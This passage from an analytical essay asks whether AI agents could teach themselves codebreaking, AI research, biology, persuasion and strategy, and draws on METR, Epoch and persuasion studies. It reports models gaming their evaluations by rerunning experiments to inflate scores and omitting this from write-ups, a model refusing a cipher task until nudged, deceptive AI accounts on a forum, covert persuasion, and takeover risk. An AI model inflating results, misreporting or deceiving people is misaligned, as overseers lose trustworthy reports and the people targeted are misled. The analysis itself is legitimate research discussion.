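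If the researcher working on AES had left the model alone at the start, giving it more time would have achieved nothing. The model refused to work on the problem because it said nobody could improve on the existing attacks. In the terms Gray uses for human learners, it had mistaken a plateau (a temporary stall) for an asymptote (a limit on further improvement). Later it looked for easy attacks and then tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher sent it a handful of short messages, mainly telling it to keep going and aim higher.

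The training that produced the model probably contributed more than either time or verification. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Those models had the same perfect check available and could also have worked for 60 hours.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four more papers, by an internal Claude model, on the lattice problems that HAWK and many other quantum-resistant systems rely on. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

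An attack that needs a large quantum computer is hard to test by running it, but the proofs are written in Lean, so software could check them. This automated part of the work that had taken Anthropic's researchers a month with AES. People still had to determine what the theorems meant for systems in use. In its initial assessment, the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the two main US standards but will probably improve.

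Codebreaking also requires less learning than hacking or AI research. A working attack is a program or a proof, and it stays useful even if the agent never gets better at finding others. One success in a thousand attempts is enough if there is a way to identify it.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Many tasks in AI research have a measurable score to improve. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster, then times the result. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It is harder to tell how much such abilities speed up research as a whole.

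The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

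| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's own capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly have clear answers, and some are nearly too easy for the models, a problem that Kinniment and colleagues also found in METR's own tests.

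METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted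 the analysis of bottlenecks.

There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier Anthropic model posed very little risk of automating research but judged the company's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic's private figures also support the estimate. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

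A doubling of progress implies that AI has sped up the researchers' own work by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

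√(L·C)

If *C* stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have been found. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

By the same formula, researchers who worked 10,000 times faster with fixed computing power would make discoveries only 100 times faster. An agent doing AI research in secret, with a hundredth of a company's computing power, would make discoveries a tenth as fast as it could with all of that computing power. The formula is very rough, and nobody has measured whether labour and computing power matter equally. But AI research clearly needs experiments, which use the same scarce chips that train and run the models.

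### Research without the researchers

METR measured how fast people and AI improve models together, but an agent teaching itself would have to work alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

Epoch AI examined this more directly with InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can discover a training method as good as one that human researchers recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips. The models had no internet access and had never seen the human researchers' paper. They had a strong existing method to beat and could measure their progress as they worked.

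Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's improvement. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying methods it already had access to. Its method also slowed training, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Epoch's answer to the question in the title was no.

Both models also corrupted their own feedback. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. A human supervisor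 can discount such scores, but if an agent trained its successor on them, the successor would be learning from noise.

The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 began to do the same but gave up after several bad experiments. InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

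Another way to test independent research is to give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and have the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two such trials, and the accompanying essay is titled with its conclusion, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two trials are a small sample, and the graders may prefer their own approach, but they can catch weaknesses that a benchmark score would hide.

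On a narrower task, models can already do better than people. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments to solve eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before, but progress in their final scores had not sped up.

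This result matters for the time argument because better-designed experiments ease the shortage of computing power. In Cotra's formula, making each experiment 2.3 times as valuable has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips. But people chose the eight problems, so TasteVal leaves out the first part of research taste, which is deciding what is worth working on.

Models also neglect good ideas they already have. Fable set a record in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes two other models that improved on their starting point by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both had considered the idea behind Fable's record, and neither tried it. They had plenty of accurate feedback, but only on the experiments they ran.

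### Building feedback for other skills

Of the three skills, AI research matters most, because an agent that was good at it could change how it learns everything else. Suppose a skill takes *n* trials to learn, each trial lasts *w* days and the agent can run *k* at once. Learning the skill then takes

n·w / k days

AI research could improve all three numbers. A better training method would reduce *n*, a simulator would cut *w* from days to seconds, and more efficient programs would allow a larger *k*. If a skill takes 100,000 week-long trials and an agent can run 100 at a time, learning it takes 7,000 days, or about 19 years. A training method that needed a hundredth as many trials would cut this to 70 days. If current models learn as little from each example as Patel estimates, training methods could improve a lot.

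Even a cleverer learner would need some of those trials. A lawyer comparing two opening arguments would still need thousands of cases to detect a small difference in how often they win, because luck also affects the verdicts. A cleverer learner could do better only by finding something more informative to observe than who won.

An agent can quickly write its own simulators and automatic graders, but they may repeat its misunderstandings. In EnvHarness, an AI designed useful practice tasks, but they still relied on checks written by people. Nobody has yet published a case of an AI building reliable feedback for a skill that people did not already know how to score.

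An agent would be most likely to learn hacking, codebreaking or AI research with help from a developer. Developers already use AI to write tasks and rubrics for their next models, and they have people to spot the bad ones and computing power to test the rest. This is still designed feedback, even if AI does most of the designing, and it could extend a model's skills long before any agent could do the same in secret. An agent on its own would have to choose a skill, build a grader for it and then compare the grader's scores with real results. It could make that comparison the same day for software, but where real results take six months, it would have to wait that long to learn whether its first grader was any good.

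## Could an agent teach itself biology, persuasion or strategy?

An agent can attack a practice cipher thousands of times using only the computer it runs on. In biology, persuasion and strategy, it has to wait for cells to grow, for people to change their minds or for governments to act. It also needs somebody to give it a laboratory, an audience or some influence.

### Skill that written instructions leave out

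Tacit knowledge is skill that written instructions do not convey. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins described how British laboratories had tried to copy a new kind of gas laser from Canada. Its designers had published how it worked, but Collins found that every team that succeeded in building one had also been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some lasers depended on details, such as the length of certain wires, that even their builders had not recognised as important.

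These teams had quick and clear feedback, because a laser either works or doesn't. But a failure gave them little idea of what was wrong. Suppose a device has 20 details, each with two plausible settings, and works only if all 20 are right. There are about a million combinations, and each failure rules out just one. Examining a working device could reveal all 20 correct settings in an afternoon.

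Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, found similar problems in state weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that the programmes' knowledge was tied to particular teams and places and was hard to transfer. One Soviet facility took years to reproduce a process that another had mastered, despite having the written procedures and some experienced staff. Secrecy made this worse by keeping people with a problem away from colleagues who had solved it, and an agent working in secret would have the same difficulty.

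Others think tacit knowledge matters less than this history suggests. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI developers' safety assessments are wrong to assume it is essential, because people can put much of it into words. Collins's example of the wires partly supports this, because anyone could write down the right length once somebody had noticed that it mattered. The weapons programmes also had other problems, including bad management, so it is unclear how much a lack of tacit knowledge contributed to their failures.

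The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical laboratory problems that textbooks rarely address. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that need no images, and notes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out a whole project. Models have improved a great deal since o3, and in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of the four biology knowledge tests described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models therefore know a lot of what experts learn in the laboratory, but a written test can't show whether they could use that knowledge there.

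### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence on that comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. Participants were taught only safety and how to use AI, and could try each task as often as they liked.

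Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled results across all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

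Experts and superforecasters had expected AI to help much more. On average, they predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% without it would complete the core tasks. They may have given too much weight to computer-based tests, where AI helps novices a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Part of the gap may come from tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. But the trial also partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive through several rounds of growth, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

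The AI models made mistakes too, particularly when analysing genetic sequences, and novices often couldn't tell. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. All the models in the trial are now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current one. It is better evidence about whether time is enough, because 144 of the 153 participants did not finish despite having the internet, real results and unlimited attempts for eight weeks.

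Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Nobody can safely test these abilities on real weapons, so developers rely on written tests and harmless stand-ins, which give them only indirect feedback about the danger.

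### Protein designs that only a laboratory could check

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence of designed proteins that bind, or attach, to each of five target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in this way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, and specialised biology models supplied the sequences of building blocks and chose the most promising candidates. It reports that OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 of these candidates in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

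The other 287 designs had also looked promising on a computer. Without a laboratory, OpenAI would have had 322 plausible designs and no way to tell which 35 worked, much like a model that has produced the right answer to a maths problem but can't pick it out. With a laboratory, a success rate of 11% is quite useful, because testing 26 designs gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, if they succeed or fail independently.

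The models did much better at changing proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound. An agent could start each round from the last round's successes, but it would need a laboratory to identify them.

Computer tests can't easily replace laboratory tests. On one computer test, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. But OpenAI has not yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. RFdiffusion's original paper reported that 19% of its designs bound in the laboratory, a higher rate than GPT-6.2 achieved, though the two laboratory results are not directly comparable. In *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, an account of earlier protein work, OpenAI acknowledges that computer tests of protein models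 are often of limited value, because better scores may not make a model more useful in the real world.

An agent could get laboratory results without hands by hiring a company or using an automated laboratory where robots handle the samples. The tacit knowledge would then belong to the company's staff or be built into the laboratory's machines. Automation also lets an agent run more trials at once, but the biology still limits how fast each trial can go.

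Hiring a laboratory has drawbacks for an agent too. The agent gets back the measurements it asked for, while a scientist at the bench might notice that a sample looks odd and work out why. Laboratory staff can also see what a customer wants them to make, and the laboratory can refuse the job. An agent that needed laboratory results to learn something dangerous would have to get past the staff repeatedly.

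### Practising on people who answer

People reply within seconds and there are billions of them, so an agent learning to persuade would have far more feedback than one learning biology. Researchers have already used such feedback to make models more persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement before and after they discussed it with an AI. They then used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the second model predicted would change the person's opinion most.

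This made open models (whose weights anyone can download) 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. One small model went from changing opinions by about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger model. The leading models of the time gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may have been more alike, so choosing between them helped less.

The researchers also trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this brought no significant improvement. One possible reason is that some of those conversations went well because the person was ready to change their mind, so a model that copied them would also have copied things that made no difference. The successful method predicted the effect of each reply, but it depended on designed feedback, because the researchers had paid tens of thousands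 of people to rate their own opinions twice.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Both the AI and the humans argued by text message, and the humans could win cash prizes.

| Persuader | Relevant experience | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | None required | 4.7 points |
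| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each, typically | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion contest | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About nine years of competition on average | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | No training specifically for the experiment | 13.9 points |

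Canvassers find out immediately whether someone will donate, yet after thousands of conversations they did about as well as the best amateurs from a three-week contest. They may have lost some of their advantage because they couldn't use their voices or faces. The debaters' coaching is a more direct test of feedback. The tool showed them how much each earlier conversation had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written instead. The debaters improved by about 1 point on average, which could be due to chance.

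The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. So a fast AI has an advantage in persuasion, but here the advantage came from fitting more facts and arguments into a conversation, which required no practice.

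These were general-purpose models instructed to persuade, so most of their ability must have transferred from other training. The instructions came from earlier experiments, which found that offering facts worked better than telling stories or appealing to people's values. An agent could give itself the same instructions, since the results are public.

The AI's advantage extended to small donations. People who had just earned a £1 bonus gave 21 pence more to charity after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than after an unrelated conversation. Giving away part of a bonus is a real decision, but it is much easier than donating money one already had.

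### When people's replies mislead

Most of this persuasive effect doesn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. An agent that practised on immediate reactions could learn the wrong lessons, because most of the changes it learned from would soon fade. If it waited to see which changes lasted, each round of practice would take months.

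People's reactions are also poor evidence of whether an argument is true. In the same study, people were hardly more likely to accuse a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and the models succeeded at both. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and said they trusted it more. But arguing for the conspiracy had little effect on what people wrote in mock social media posts, while arguing against it had a large effect. So even someone's stated belief can be a poor guide to what they will do.

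If an agent's only goal is to persuade, a false argument that works is a success. But if it also used people's reactions to check its own understanding of a subject, it could become sure of something false, like the typhoid doctor.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to pay attention, unlike most people outside them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers told it to start arguing covertly against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. They left it unchanged for the other users, some of whom had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy at the end.

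Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure. A more sensitive scale showed a slight effect. The open conversation moved opinion by 21 points, partly because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

The chatbot had few chances to argue for the policy. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy, 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw the policy mentioned. But people who gave it more chances were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect growing. The users it was supposed to persuade were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

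The chatbot followed fixed instructions throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether it could learn to do better. But the results show how hard learning would be. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations reliably, an experimenter needs roughly

15.7 / d²

people in each of two groups. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, so about 120 people per group would be enough. The covert effect was 0.034, which would take about 13,600. If one covert method were a fifth better than another, telling them apart would take about 340,000 people per group, and somebody would have to find out what they all believed. A company with a popular chatbot has that many users, but an agent working alone probably doesn't.

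### Persuasion outside experiments

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) weighs the laboratory results against what has happened outside the lab. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention as well as winning arguments.

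The strongest case for a higher rating comes from a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there that were more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. People on the forum publicly mark the replies that change their minds, so an AI could practise on feedback that nobody designed for it. But these people have asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than others. The accounts also lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor, so an agent that learned from those marks could learn to deceive.

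Most people don't ask to be persuaded, and many don't reply to someone who tries. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a US campaign that used chatbots to text voters in 2026. Only 1.7% responded. Tadepalli concludes that AI's persuasive skill in experiments has not turned into real influence, and treats this as a warning about other skills that are hard to check. This may be too pessimistic, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot and campaigns are still learning to use the technology. But a chatbot that can win an argument may still fail to get people to engage, and it gets little information from the 98% who don't reply.

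### Strategy, where every case is different

Tadepalli also looks at the 2026 midterm elections. Republican groups accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One might expect the reverse if the ads had been very effective, but so many other things affect an election that a strategist could learn little about the ads from its result.

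Strategy means choosing actions over months or years to reach a goal that others may be trying to block. As with the lawyer's opening argument, a small improvement in the chance of success can take thousands of cases to detect. The United States, for example, has held 60 presidential elections since 1788, under very different conditions. More cases become available only as they happen, and opponents adapt once they have seen a method work.

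AI can learn strategy very well in games, which it can play any number of times. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had taken part in more than one game in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. A chess program that learns to beat itself will usually beat people too, but Diplomacy requires players to cooperate, and copies of a program can develop habits that make sense only to one another. Meta therefore trained Cicero on records of games between people as well as through self-play. An agent that practised politics against copies of itself might become excellent at dealing with those copies but misjudge real politicians.

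Game designers also fix the rules and decide what counts as winning. A government can break a treaty, invent a new weapon or change its aims, and its advisers may disagree for decades about whether a war was worth fighting. A simulator of world politics would have to include possibilities that its builder hadn't thought of.

### Forecasting events and steering them

History does provide plenty of feedback on forecasting, because forecasting questions eventually have answers. An AI can practise on thousands of resolved questions, provided it hasn't read about the outcomes. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues did this in 2025 with two models of 14 billion weights each. Each model reasoned through every question several times, making a forecast each time, and training favoured the reasoning that led to forecasts closer to what happened. The models became 7 to 10% more accurate.

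ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already have closed. But the archive contains far fewer long-range questions, and Tetlock found that human experts' accuracy falls towards chance when they forecast several years ahead.

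Even a good forecaster may be a poor strategist. A forecaster can learn to predict which countries will go to war without knowing how to prevent war, just as a model can learn from hospital records which patients will die without knowing which drug would save them. To choose well, an agent has to compare the results of different actions, but it can observe only the result of the action taken. Suppose an agent estimates that a peace offer has a 60% chance of ending a war and a blockade has a 40% chance. If the government makes the offer, nobody will be able to score the forecast about the blockade. And if governments always choose the option with the higher estimate, the agent will never discover which options it underrates.

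Some parts of strategy give useful feedback. A campaign can send two versions of a message to random groups of voters and count the replies, and an army can time how long its supplies take to arrive. An agent could become very good at these parts while learning little about which war to fight or which voters to court. This would be another case of the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein found in people.

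The best reply from those who fear an AI strategist is that human leaders get poor feedback too, since they learn from a handful of confusing cases. The AI would only have to do better than its human opponents, not master strategy. A model that has read far more history and can consider far more options might beat them without practice. Results from games can't settle whether it would, because a program can practise a game in a way it couldn't practise real politics.

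### Comparing the feedback

| Skill | Speed | Cost of a trial | Repeatability | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Days to months | Moderate to high | Good, once a method is reliable | High, though failures often go unexplained |
| Persuasion, judged by replies | Seconds to minutes | Very low | High, but each person reacts differently | Low, because people miss falsehoods and most effects fade |
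| Persuasion, judged by lasting belief | Months | Moderate, since someone has to survey people | Needs thousands of people | Better, though people may not act on what they say |
| Strategy | Months to decades | Very high | Almost none | Low, because luck and other causes affect the result |

Money would help most in biology, where it pays for more trials at once and the results are hard to fake. In persuasion, it could pay for surveys, but an agent would still need a large audience that kept listening for months, which the companies that run popular chatbots already have. In strategy, even a government with an unlimited budget can't repeat the same crisis to try a different response.

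## How should capability forecasts take feedback into account?

In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved up their predictions of when AI will outperform people at almost everything. Most were reacting to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence for that estimate comes from tasks with clear answers. Anyone who uses the estimate to forecast other abilities has to assume something about how AI will learn them.

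### Forecasts of superhuman AI

Cotra writes that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If AI lets researchers do ten days' work in one, they will build the next model sooner, and that model will speed them up further. Cotra takes into account the computing power that experiments need. But the extrapolation also assumes that AI will get better at choosing research directions as its benchmark scores rise, and that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. METR's public evidence doesn't establish either assumption.

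The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its methods during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still relied on METR's time horizons for programming. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him and he lowered his estimate of the time horizon such an AI would need from three years to one.

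Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted by August 2026 that any time horizon, however long, would show that an AI could replace programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They track the speed-up minus 1, so a rise from 1.5 times to 2 counts as one doubling and a rise from 2 to 3 as the next. This measure is closer to real work, because a programmer's day includes decisions that no test can score, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

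After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company would choose such an AI on its own over the world's best researchers without AI. Extrapolating AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

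That earliest date depends on a strong assumption about AI's judgement. In the typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with InnovationEval, in which leading models could not match one published training method. However, companies also have stronger models that outsiders can't test.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. AI would then have at most a year or so after automating AI research to master law, management and policy, where a single result can take longer than that to arrive. It would have to learn these skills from archives, by transfer from other skills, or from far fewer trials than today's models need.

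Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI can learn a task by current methods only if the task is "grindable". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Patel nevertheless expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. So someone who takes the shortage of feedback seriously can still expect it to delay AI by only a few years.

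Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method for training models on human preferences. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development doesn't slow down. He also thinks the risk that AI takes over in that time is nearer 10% than 1%.

According to Patel, Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it. This is a strong claim about how well skills learned there transfer to the outside world. The persuasion experiments give it some support, since general-purpose models beat elite debaters without practising on people. OpenAI's protein designs are evidence against it, because laboratory tests rejected almost nine in ten designs that had looked promising on a computer. Christiano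 also expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it would learn more from each slow trial, but the trials would still take as long.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and separates the date when somebody develops an AI from the date when it affects the physical world. Slow feedback could delay the second date even if it didn't delay the first.

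### Would faster research sustain itself?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, model what happens once AI can do all AI research. Better AI does more research, but good ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If computing power doesn't hold research back, and doubling the software doubles the rate of research, each doubling takes

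2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. If *r* is 1.5, each later doubling takes 79% as long as the last, and five doublings take about 20 months. If *r* is 0.75, each takes 26% longer than the last, and five take just over four years.

Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, because software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They consider two obstacles. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. If every generation took three months to train, there could be only four a year, whatever *r* was. They reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training more efficient, so these limits could loosen as AI improves.

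Both obstacles concern the number of trials, not whether the results are right. A company might run a thousand experiments a day and still choose the wrong AI model if its tests reward something other than good research. The model also covers only research on AI software, so it gives no reason to think that a laboratory culture would grow faster or that voters would report their lasting opinions sooner.

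Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, weighs the same two forces and reaches the opposite conclusion. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which would put Eth and Davidson's *r* well below 1. That argument depends on diminishing returns, so it would hold even if every research result were accurate. Naam also argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, but that claim is about today's models and could soon be out of date.

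Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The finding weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it, because progress can speed up for a while and then settle at a new pace.

Lambert expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to AI research but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. Much of the friction comes from feedback. An agent can easily lower a model's error on a test set, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires watching many measures at once. Lambert thinks models will stall at this because the goal is too broad, much as their writing stalled because readers want conflicting things.

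This assumes that developers won't find good enough signals for such broad goals. That may be too pessimistic, since rubrics and trained judges have already brought modest gains on professional and creative work. A doubled pace also fits poorly with a straight line, though Lambert was describing how several years would look in hindsight.

### What biologists' forecasts got wrong

Forecasters of biological risk have evidence from both written tests and a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected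 AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Safeguards greatly lowered these forecasts. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

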